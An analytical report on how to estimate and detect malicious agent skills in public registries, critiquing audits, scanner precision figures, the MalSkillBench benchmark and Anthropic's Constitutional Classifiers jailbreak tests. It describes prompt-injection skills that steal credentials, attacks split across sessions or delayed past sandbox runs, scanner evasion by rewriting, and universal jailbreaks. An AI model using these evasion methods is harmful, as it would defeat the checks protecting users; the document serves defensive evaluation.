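Counting installations can make exposure to attacks look larger than it is. According to Yang and colleagues, the registry SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files, and its popular skills have millions of recorded installations. Millions of uneventful installations are good evidence about accidents, since careless code could go wrong in any of them. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attack also requires someone to think of it and decide to try it. In the first weeks after Anthropic introduced skills, almost nobody may have been trying to exploit them, however many people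 were using them. The relevant sample size for deliberate harm is closer to the number of serious attempts, which defenders rarely know.

The assumption that cases are independent fails when they come in batches. In Koi's audit of ClawHub, 11.9% of skills were malicious. Without the single campaign that apparently produced nearly all of them, there would have been 6 among 2,522, or 0.24%. One group's decision to attack therefore raised the rate about fiftyfold. An auditor who arrived just before the campaign could have read hundreds of skills, found none that were malicious, and had no warning of the campaign.

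Batches also reduce the effective number of trials. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 clean skills, 30 from each of 100 publishers. If each publisher is either wholly honest or wholly malicious, the auditor has observed only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% of publishers instead of 0.1% of skills. Usually skills from the same publisher are only partly alike, so survey statisticians divide the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each batch and r is the correlation within it. With r = 0.1, the 3,000 skills count as about 770 independent trials, and the bound is 0.39%.

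Random sampling answers part of this objection. If the auditor draws skills at random from the whole registry, the rule of three gives a valid bound for that registry on that day, regardless of how the malicious skills cluster. The bound doesn't cover the following week, when a new publisher may upload 300 skills at once.

### Whether a reacting adversary has a fixed probability

Terrorism analysts had a long dispute over the assumption that the future will resemble the past. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method first used to study nuclear reactor accidents. The version in dispute multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended applying the method to terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism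 Risk* (2010). They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of a terrorist attack and judging the probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can react to a risk assessment. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. One attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the middle one. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had seen it. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might try whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, so any ranking would come true, even a random one.

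Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can still learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence, 100,000 if the defender concentrated on that plan, and 200,000 if the defender split the budget between both. From what both sides know at the start, B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A.

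Brown and Cox calculate that in this case splitting the budget saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending B alone. Extending the calculation to the other two possibilities they describe gives these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend B alone | Defend both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
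| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker chooses A is 0%, 40% or 30% in the three rows, although the plans have not changed. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists the probabilities compatible with what is known and chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here is defending both targets.

Past frequencies can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, elite attackers succeeded in 50% of type A attacks and 91% of type B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. Both groups did better with B, but elite attackers had mostly used A and ordinary attackers mostly B, so overall A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and B attacks only 11%. A defender who saw only these overall rates would naturally strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed both groups towards B,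 each group's success rate would roughly double.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, defended probabilistic assessment. As Brown and Cox quote them, their main objections were that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they assess probabilities, that the "simple toy examples" came with no proof that the proposed methods would scale up to real terrorism, and that the claim that expert forecasts are slightly worse than random guesses was unproven. On forecasting, they cited a US military system for predicting international crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision.

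In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Their reply about the crisis-prediction system matters most for harms without a record. They quoted an evaluation which found that very simple models, relying largely on whether a country was already in crisis, came close to those standards. A model that used only the past would miss every new outbreak of conflict, because it always predicts that current conditions will continue. In the same way, a forecast that there will be no malicious skills because there have been none would have been right every day until the first attack.

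Brown and Cox are right that a past frequency is not a fixed property of an adversary. But the point about scale also has some force, because a counterexample shows that the method can fail, not how often it does, or that robust optimisation would do better when there are thousands of targets and attack methods that nobody has listed. The example doesn't remove the need for probabilities either. A defender who was 70% sure that the attacker could find out nothing useful, and assigned the other 30% to the attacker researching only B, would expect 96,000 deaths if they defended B and about 127,000 if they defended both. To prefer defending both, the defender has to doubt those percentages or care especially about the worst case. Brown and Cox themselves accept that defenders can model what an attacker might learn.

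So it makes sense to give an adversary a probability of attack, as long as it is conditional on a particular defence and on what the attacker knows. A registry that scans every upload and finds few malicious skills has learned something about attacks under scanning, but much less about what would happen if it stopped scanning or if attackers worked out what the scanner ignores. Axelsson noted that makers of commercial intrusion detectors would be unable to keep their detection patterns secret, and that skilled intruders would vary their methods in response. In a large US military evaluation, detection rates had already fallen sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

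### When a lack of reports is good evidence

The argument works best for accidents that people notice, in a system that stays the same. Suppose three million unrelated users install one fixed version of a skill that runs entirely on their own computers, and nobody reports that it deleted their files. If half of the people who lost files would report it, the skill probably deletes files in fewer than 2 in a million installations.

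The same three million installations would provide almost no evidence about whether the skill copies passwords, since few victims would notice. If the skill fetches new instructions from its publisher each time it runs, even the conclusion about deleted files holds only until the publisher changes those instructions.

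## Checking suspects by static and dynamic analysis

Researchers can examine the skills already in circulation instead of waiting for reports. Static analysis, which reads files without running them, takes little enough effort to do for a whole registry, and it covers code that would rarely run. On 200 skills that people had labelled, the scanner built by Liu, Wang and colleagues found risky patterns with 86.7% precision and 82.5% sensitivity. But the scanner couldn't reliably distinguish theft from carelessness, and static analysis can't show that a line of code ever runs.

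Scanners that only match known signatures avoid most false alarms, but they miss many malicious skills. In the tests reported in *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills and caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. A scanner from the security company Snyk wrongly flagged 82 harmless skills and caught 28.7% of the malicious ones.

Running a skill in an isolated environment, or sandbox, gives more direct evidence. If a fake password planted in the sandbox turns up in traffic to an unknown server, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. But a test run takes longer than a scan, and it shows only what the skill did on that occasion. Researchers therefore often scan everything and run only what looks suspicious. This means a skill that passes the scan never gets a test run, even if it would have behaved badly in one.

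### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues first wrote 14 patterns based on known attacks. They tried out candidates on 200 randomly chosen skills and kept the patterns that appeared in documented incidents or published lists of risks to AI agents.

The researchers then used software to search every skill for the patterns, with simple text-matching rules for the code. One rule matched scripts that read a stored setting with a name containing "key", "token" or "password", and another matched commands that download a program and immediately run it. Such rules work poorly on free-form English, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, text hidden in comments or invisible characters, and wording that pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. In all, 4,287 skills matched at least one pattern, and the researchers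 set the others aside as probably harmless.

The researchers ran each of the 4,287 candidate skills in its own sandbox, where they planted fake access keys and recorded network traffic, system calls and changes to files. They ran each skill three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds, using the commands in its documentation and inputs that GPT-5.2 had written to represent typical, unusual and hostile use. Human reviewers then checked the 762 skills that sent out the fake keys, contacted an address that their documentation didn't mention, unpacked hidden code, or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

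Two researchers independently read the logs and code for all 762 skills and compared what each one did with what it was supposed to do. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools, such as credential managers and diagnostic programs, whose suspicious behaviour served a legitimate purpose.

| Stage | Skills | Share that the reviewers eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|
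| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Gave a signal when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | |

The test runs cut the number of skills each reviewer had to read from 4,287 to 762. At 15 to 30 minutes a skill, that would take each reviewer 190 to 380 hours instead of 1,100 to 2,100.

### The reported precision of 99.6%

Liu, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for combined static and dynamic analysis in a test on 300 skills, half of them malicious. Outside that test, reviewers judged only 20.6% of the skills that triggered both analyses to be malicious.

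That test was much easier than searching a registry, because it used examples that the pipeline had already sorted correctly. The researchers drew the 150 malicious skills from the 157 that their pipeline had found. They drew the 150 harmless skills from those that had matched no pattern, and checked them by hand. The test therefore included no attacks that the pipeline had missed, and none of the harmless tools that had behaved suspiciously in the sandbox.

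The figure also doesn't fit the other numbers in the paper. The researchers divided the 300 skills into five groups of 60 and report an average of 0.6 false positives per group, or three in total. Even if the pipeline caught all 150 malicious skills, its precision would be 150/153, or 98.0%. The error may have come from dividing 150 by 150.6, which gives 99.6% but combines the true positives from the whole test with the average false positives for one group.

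When malicious skills are rare, the difference between 98.0% and 99.6% specificity has a large effect on precision. Three false alarms among 150 harmless skills is a false-positive rate of 2%. In a registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and precision would be 7% even with perfect sensitivity. The same calculation gives a precision of 29% at 99.6% specificity, which is equivalent to 0.6 false alarms among the 150 harmless skills.

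The paper also describes 99.6% as a 90-fold improvement on Cisco's scanner, whose precision it puts at 1.1% at most, assuming that the scanner catches every malicious skill. Such a scanner would have a precision of at least 50% on a test set that is half malicious, so the 1.1% must refer to a population in which malicious skills are rare. The fair comparison is between the 1.1% and the 20.6% precision that the two automated steps achieved in the registries, which is about 19 times as high.

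None of this measures the precision of the final list of 157, because the reviewers' verdicts are themselves the labels. Only a second opinion, such as Yang and colleagues' relabelling, can test those verdicts. The original reviewers' 94.5% agreement is also hard to interpret. On 762 skills it would mean about 42 disagreements, but they report only nine.

### The 4,130 unconfirmed candidates

Two researchers reviewed a random tenth of the unconfirmed candidates (413 of 4,130 skills) to find out what the test runs had missed. They judged eight (1.9%) to be real attacks. These skills stored something harmful in one session and ran it in a later one, so no single session revealed the attack. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. A 1.9% rate across all 4,130 candidates would mean about 78 missed attacks, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 155 because the sample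 contained only eight.

How common malicious skills are, and how well the pipeline found them, depends on how many of the dormant skills count as cases:

| Skills counted as cases | Number | Prevalence | Share that the pipeline confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills | 157 | 0.16% | 100%, by definition |
| Confirmed skills and missed attacks | 235 | 0.24% | 67% |
| The same, plus one in ten dormant skills | 620 | 0.63% | 25% |
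| The same, plus all dormant skills | 4,084 | 4.2% | 4% |

The figure in the last row is probably much too high, partly because the audit had no category for ordinary harmless skills. It sorted skills into dormant malware, security tools and missed attacks, but the patterns would also match many harmless skills. For example, a skill that reads an access key and sends it to a weather service matches two of the patterns, and Liu, Chen and colleagues note that reading such settings may be ordinary configuration. It would be surprising if a random sample of 413 contained no such skills.

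The audit also conflicts with the earlier review. Of the 4,130 candidates, 605 gave a signal but were not confirmed, and the researchers had described most of these as harmless tools. That makes at least 303 harmless tools, or 7.3% of the candidates, whereas the audit implies about 200. The "dormant" category may therefore include some harmless skills.

The evidence for 0.24% is much better, since it is based on attacks that reviewers identified. But 0.24% is still a minimum, because it excludes dormant skills and attacks that matched no pattern.

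### A second search of the registries

MalSkills, the detector behind the earlier figure of 0.27%, checks skills without running them. Wang, He and colleagues (*Elementary, My Dear Watson*, 2026) designed it to connect evidence from different files. In their main example, the files look reasonable individually but together leak the user's cloud password: a skill's instructions ask the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file copies the password into the report, and a script uploads it.

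MalSkills first lists sensitive operations, such as reading a password or contacting a server, using 2,665 rules and a language model. It then builds a graph that shows how data moves between them. Finally, it uses fixed patterns and a language model to assess whether the connected operations amount to an attack. When the researchers removed the language model from this last step, the false-positive rate on their test set rose from 5% to 49%.

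On that test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, the complete system had a precision of 95%. When it searched some 150,000 skills, it flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, a precision of 65%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower precision to the rarity of malicious skills. The results by registry support this explanation. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills on ClawHub, where about 0.6% of all skills turned out to be malicious, but only 25 of 97 in Skills Directory, where about 0.07% were.

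However, rarity alone would have caused a much larger fall. At a false-positive rate of 5%, MalSkills would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but it raised only 220, a rate of about 0.15%. This is probably because the harmless skills in the test were popular ones from ClawHub, which may do more complicated things than the average skill. A false-positive rate doesn't automatically transfer either, because it depends on which harmless skills a detector examines.

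The two studies differ more within the registries they share than in their overall figures of 0.16% and 0.27%. On skills.rest, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.08% of skills as malicious, and Wang and colleagues about 0.6%. On SkillsMP, the figures were 0.19% and about 0.3%. Wang and colleagues collected fewer skills from both registries, at a different time, so the gap could reflect changes in the registries as well as differences in method.

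Wang and colleagues also tested the first team's published pipeline on their 200 skills. It caught 9 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 10 of the harmless ones. They blame the text-matching rules at the start, since later steps can't recover what those rules miss. They also acknowledge that the pipeline was built for a survey and not as a standalone detector.

They then tried to repeat the original findings. Only 57 of the 157 malicious skills were still available, and the pipeline detected 6 of them. The files may have changed since then, and servers that the skills contacted may have disappeared. The second team may also have used a different language model. Results from a pipeline that includes test runs can be hard to reproduce, which is a good reason to preserve the logs as well as the files.

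A third search covered about 134,000 skills from three registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a precision of 83% on a sample of flagged skills that people reviewed, or 89% if tools made for security testing also count as malicious. As with the other searches, these figures don't show how many malicious skills the detector missed.

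### What running a skill adds

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) is the most direct comparison of static and dynamic evidence. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues gave the same AI system different kinds of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and asked it for a verdict on each.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's content | 54 | 21 |
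| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and test run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

With static findings, the system flagged far fewer skills, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed almost two thirds of the attacks. The static rules came from general collections for finding malware and backdoors, so they had little to match when an attack was written in plain English. The system may have treated a lack of matches as evidence that a skill was safe. Evidence from a test run reduced both false alarms and missed attacks, and adding the static findings to it caught five more malicious skills without raising more false alarms.

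It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from running the skills. In the sandbox, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill, tried the safe parts, and wrote down which unsafe steps it had skipped and why. The system that gave the verdict used smaller Qwen models, so the "dynamic" evidence also gave it Claude's reading of the skill. One could separate the effect of Claude's reading from the effect of running the skills by giving the system Claude's comments on the files without any test run.

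*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a method that first works out what a skill might attack and then sets up a situation in which the attack could happen. To test a skill that organises files, for example, it could add a file of login details and ask the agent to tidy the folder. The method caught 88% of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of 50 harmless ones. The most accurate static scanner in the comparison caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%.

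One of the malicious skills was presented as a tool for tidying up reports. Its script would send the agent's login details to an outside server if a report contained a word such as "archive". During the test, the agent read the script and refused to run it, so nothing left the sandbox. Lan and Xiao reasonably labelled the skill harmful, but the evidence from the test run came from reading the code rather than running it.

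Their other experiment gives clearer support for dynamic analysis. An automated attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills, each time keeping the version that looked least suspicious to static scanners. One scanner went from catching all 20 to catching none after one round, and another did so after two. *Runtime Skill Audit* still caught 19 or 20 in every round, because the rewritten skills had to keep their harmful behaviour. However, the attacker never used feedback from *Runtime Skill Audit*, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attacker trying to defeat it.

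### What a test run misses

A skill can delay an attack until the test is over. It can also spread the attack over several sessions, as the eight skills in the audit did. If every test starts with a fresh sandbox, anything the skill stored in the previous session is gone.

Other attacks depend on the environment they run in. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious one skill that downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, is on a company's live server and is running outside working hours. Even a skill that steals login files unconditionally has nothing to steal in an empty sandbox. Safety precautions can also hide behaviour. The researchers recorded outgoing traffic but blocked it, so they could see a skill try to download a program but not what the program would have done.

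Some malicious programs check whether they are in a sandbox and stop if they are, so they often leave unusually short records there. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites estimates that 40% to 80% of conventional malware uses at least one evasive technique. A detector trained on sandbox records can learn to treat a short record as a sign of malware. This works in the sandbox but fails on users' computers, where the same programs keep running.

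Malicious instructions pose a different problem, because they do nothing until an agent reads and follows them. In the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in the SKILL.md files. When describing their sandbox, they mention scripts and generated inputs, but no agent that would carry out instructions. Without one, a skill that relies on a sentence such as "copy every email to this address" would appear harmless.

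Adding an agent makes the test results partly random. If an agent obeyed a malicious instruction in 30% of runs, independently each time, three runs would miss the attack 34% of the time and five would miss it 17% of the time. That rate may also be specific to one model, so a skill whose attack fails against the sandbox's agent could still succeed against a user's agent.

### The cost of longer and more realistic runs

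Longer runs have limited value for conventional malware. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that 98% of the code blocks that ran during testing did so within the first two minutes. But this figure excludes code that never ran during the test, so it is weak evidence about a program that waits until the next day. Two minutes may also be too short for skills, since an agent needs time to read the instructions and decide what to do. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed five minutes.

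Monitoring can also take up part of the running time. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) ran each program for five minutes, but the recording software slowed the programs so much that this equalled about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal running.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used a server with 64 processor cores. If it could run 64 skills at once, longer tests would take roughly this long:

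| Test | 4,287 candidates | All 98,380 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Four runs of one minute | 4.5 hours | 4 days |
| Four runs of five minutes | 22 hours | 21 days |
| One run of 24 hours | 67 days | 4 years |

Computing time is therefore not a strong reason to leave most skills out of a one-minute test. The time people spend reviewing results might be, because running 23 times as many skills would produce more signals to check. Testing each skill for a full day is impractical for a whole registry, and an attacker could still evade the test by delaying the harmful behaviour for two days.

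More realistic tests take more preparation. Lan and Xiao had to supply plausible requests, files, fake accounts and saved memories, along with imitations of applications such as Gmail. They also needed a way to repair failed tests, since a harmful skill that crashes at the start could look safe. Using models also takes computing time. In the study by Truong-Le and colleagues, reaching a verdict took an average of 156 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight graphics processors, not counting the test run. At that speed, assessing the 4,287 candidates one at a time would take nearly eight days, and assessing the full 98,380 would take about six months.

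Trying every possible situation would take too long. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the user is an administrator, produce 1,024 combinations. Testing each candidate for one minute in every combination would occupy the same server for about 48 days.

Testers can save effort by using static analysis to choose the situation. If the code waits 24 hours, the tester can set the clock forward, and if it checks for a company server, the tester can give the sandbox a suitable name. This would have been a useful next step for the roughly 385 dormant skills in the audit, because the reviewers had already found the triggers and could have met each condition and watched what the skill did.

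## Constructed attacks as stand-ins for real ones

Static and dynamic analysis need something to examine. A new registry may not contain any attacks yet, and a company that wants to keep its model from helping people make chemical weapons has to act before anyone succeeds. Researchers in this position write the attacks themselves, or have a model write them.

Researchers construct attacks for three purposes, which make different demands on the data. One is to show that an attack is possible. A single working example is enough, such as Cato CTRL's ransomware skill, and it doesn't have to resemble anything a criminal would write. A comparison makes the demonstration more useful. Jiang and colleagues gave six models harmful tasks with and without a matching skill. The average harm score of the answers was 0.27 without the skill, 0.47 with it, and 0.76 when the user only asked the agent to carry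 out the skill's purpose, without stating the harmful task. So skills can weaken a model's refusals, but the experiment doesn't measure how often anyone uses them that way.

Training a detector takes many varied examples of attacks, along with harmless examples that resemble them, so that the detector can learn the difference. Some labels can be wrong, and the proportions needn't be realistic.

Measuring a detector is more demanding. The labels have to be right, nobody should have trained or tuned the detector on the samples, and the samples have to resemble the attacks it will face. The test also needs harmless items. In tests reported in *MalSkillBench*, the prompt-injection detector Attention Tracker flagged all 3,944 malicious skills, but also all 4,000 harmless ones.

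### Generating skills to fill a grid

Of those 3,944 malicious skills, 703 came from real use, 27 from the test suites of existing detectors, and 3,214 from an automated process. MalSkillBench first classifies attacks in a grid by vector, behaviour and insertion strategy.

The attack vector is where the malicious content sits: in the code, in the written instructions (prompt injection), or split between them so that neither part looks fully malicious alone. The behaviour is what the attack does. Nine behaviours, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files for ransom, act on the computer and can use any vector. Another six, such as redirecting the agent's goal or biasing its answers, act on the agent's reasoning and work only through prompt injection. The insertion strategy is how the content fits into the skill. For example, malicious code can be a new file or part of an existing function,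 and a malicious instruction can shape the whole skill or take up a sentence or two. Combining these options gives 108 cells.

| Vector | Behaviours × strategies | Cells | Candidates | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 × 4 | 36 | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Prompt injection | 15 × 3 | 45 | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Mixed | 9 × 3 | 27 | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Total | | 108 | 3,757 | 3,214 | 85.6% |

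To fill a cell, the software retrieves two examples of the behaviour from a pool of 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 texts from collections of prompt injections and similar attacks. It never uses an example twice. It also picks one of 3,458 harmless skills as a disguise. A version of Qwen3.5 with its tendency to refuse removed then writes the malicious skill and a list of the traces the attack should leave.

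Next, a coding agent in a sandbox receives an ordinary request that matches the skill's advertised purpose. The skill passes if at least one of the listed traces appears within six minutes, or if another model, GPT-5.4-mini, is at least 70% confident that the intended behaviour occurred. If the skill fails, the generator receives a description of what went wrong and tries again, up to three times.

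Yields were lowest, at 62.5%, for instructions hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters. The paper treats the yields as a measure of how hard each kind of attack is to carry out, because every candidate went through the same procedure. But one model wrote all the candidates, so the yield for prompt injection may be lower partly because this model writes poor prompt injections.

The 75.8% isn't a success rate either, because a prompt-injection skill also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused to obey. Some of the 1,300 may therefore never have caused harm in the sandbox. Including them is reasonable in a test of scanners, because an attack that fails is still malicious. But they could make the test easier, since an attack that an agent can spot is probably easier for a scanner to spot too.

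The six-minute limit also excludes delayed attacks, so the generated set can't show whether a detector catches them.

The labels seem accurate. Two reviewers checked 300 generated skills, 100 for each vector, and agreed with every label. By the rule of three, the error rate for each vector could still be as high as about 3%. Yang and colleagues later found two skills with no malicious content in their sample of 150. They found these while reading skills that detectors had missed, so there may have been others.

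### What the detectors caught

The best detectors in the MalSkillBench tests used a language model, either alone or combined with other checks. The middle columns of this table cover the generated attacks, and the last two cover the full test.

| Detector | Code | Prompt injection | Mixed | All malicious skills | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 23.4% |
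| Cisco, rules and model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 35.6% | 9.6% |

Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the prompt injection attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on them. That description fits AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner better, since each caught only about a third of the skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers.

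VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Snyk's scanner also did better on the real ones, catching 77.2% of them compared with 28.7% of the full set. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the real ones, catching 74.0% compared with 86.6%. Someone who tested only on real skills would therefore have preferred VirusTotal to AI-Infra-Guard, even though AI-Infra-Guard caught four times as many malicious skills in the full set.

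*MalSkillBench* explains the swing by the mix of attacks. Most of the real skills deliver malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising, while the full set contains many attacks that involve no malware. The paper's numbers suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because VirusTotal's sensitivity also differed between real and generated skills that deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of the 609 real ones, but its sensitivity for real and generated ones combined was 73.3%, so it can have caught only a handful of the 220 generated ones, or a few per cent.

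The likely reason is that antivirus engines mostly recognise known files. The researchers found the real skills through public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies could often have added them already, but nobody had reported the generated skills. The two scores therefore measure partly different things, namely how well VirusTotal recognises known attacks and how well it recognises new ones.

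### A safeguard trained on constructed attacks

Anthropic has used constructed attacks for training as well as testing. It wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field. This matters for chemical or biological weapons because making one takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

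In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a safeguard they trained almost entirely on generated text. They wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each kind. Software then translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invented further attacks. The researchers added harmless text and trained two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

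Including permitted content in the constitution helped limit false alarms. More training data and a wider range of rewriting methods both made the classifiers more robust. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the constitution and generate new data without waiting for incidents.

The researchers then paid people to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result showed that the classifiers could be robust but not that they could be used in a product. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed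 that error.

The researchers tested an improved version on constructed attacks. With its classifiers, the model refused over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using a collection of jailbreaks that included these attempts.

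None of the constructed methods worked on all ten questions, which suggested that the system would also withstand universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work, reports that the company opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

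The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In the constructed test, an average of 4.4% of a fixed list of attacks succeeded. The participants could see what failed and change their approach, and a single success was enough to show that a universal jailbreak existed. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have responded to attackers.

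*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, also trained on generated data, whose classifiers read each answer together with the prompt that led to it. To save computing power, a probe first checks every conversation by applying a simple formula to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which helps decide what to block. During a month of testing, the system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing power needed.

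Red-teamers, people paid to test a system by attacking it, made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The earlier design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but there are too few vulnerabilities to establish this.

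The result also depends on who attacks. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by earlier red-teamers, none of whom had written any of the training data. Splitting the data by person is a good precaution, because a classifier trained on some of a person's attacks could score well on the rest by recognising that person's habits.

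### From constructed attacks to real ones

People who test a detector on constructed attacks usually want to conclude that it will catch real ones. This follows if three things are true:

1. The grid covers what attackers will do.
2. The samples in each cell resemble the ones that attackers would write.
3. The detector responds to the attack, not to traces of the generator.

The researchers could place all 703 real skills in the MalSkillBench grid, which is some evidence that it has good coverage. But people had already recognised those skills as malicious, so an attack of a kind that nobody had thought of would be missing from both the grid and the collection used to check it. The grid also treats each skill separately, while Yang and colleagues cite recent research on attacks spread over several skills, each of which passes a scanner on its own.

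Since June 2026, Anthropic has similarly found large-scale misuse of its models that other methods had not identified. It uses a method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after responding. A company can miss whole patterns of misuse even if it can see its own traffic and has thought hard about what attackers might do.

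The best evidence on whether the samples resemble real attacks comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran the same detectors on generated and real skills. This table gives the sensitivities of four detectors using GPT-5.4, and of two that also run on rules alone.

| Detector | Generated skills from MalSkillBench | Real skills from MalSkillBench | Real skills from the set of 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 91.3% | 98.6% | 38.9% |
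| skillspector (NVIDIA) | 92.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| skill-vetter | 94.7% | 100% | 66.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.0% | 93.2% | 47.4% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 44.7% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| skillspector, rules only | 42.7% | 41.2% | 95.8% |

The detectors that used GPT-5.4 scored within ten points of their generated-skill scores on the first set of real skills. Their generated-skill scores were poor predictors of their scores on the second real set, which ranged from 6 points higher to 52 points lower. The two rule-based detectors scored equally well on generated skills, but one caught almost all of the second set and the other almost none.

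This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because copies of a single template probably make up most of the 95 skills upheld out of the 157. The last column would then mainly show whether each detector recognised that template. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 caught 9, about as many as if it had missed every copy and caught nearly everything else.

Real attacks can also be harder to detect because they contain less content. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of the generated code attacks but 72.9% of the real skills that deliver malware. *MalSkillBench* attributes this gap to real skills that consist of little more than a short description and the name of a fake program to install, which gives a language model little to assess.

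Constructed data can carry traces of its generator, which is a particular danger when training a detector. One model wrote all the generated skills, starting from harmless skills on SkillsMP, while the harmless skills in the test came from ClawHub. A detector trained on this data could score well by learning that model's writing style or the differences between the two registries, without learning anything about attacks.

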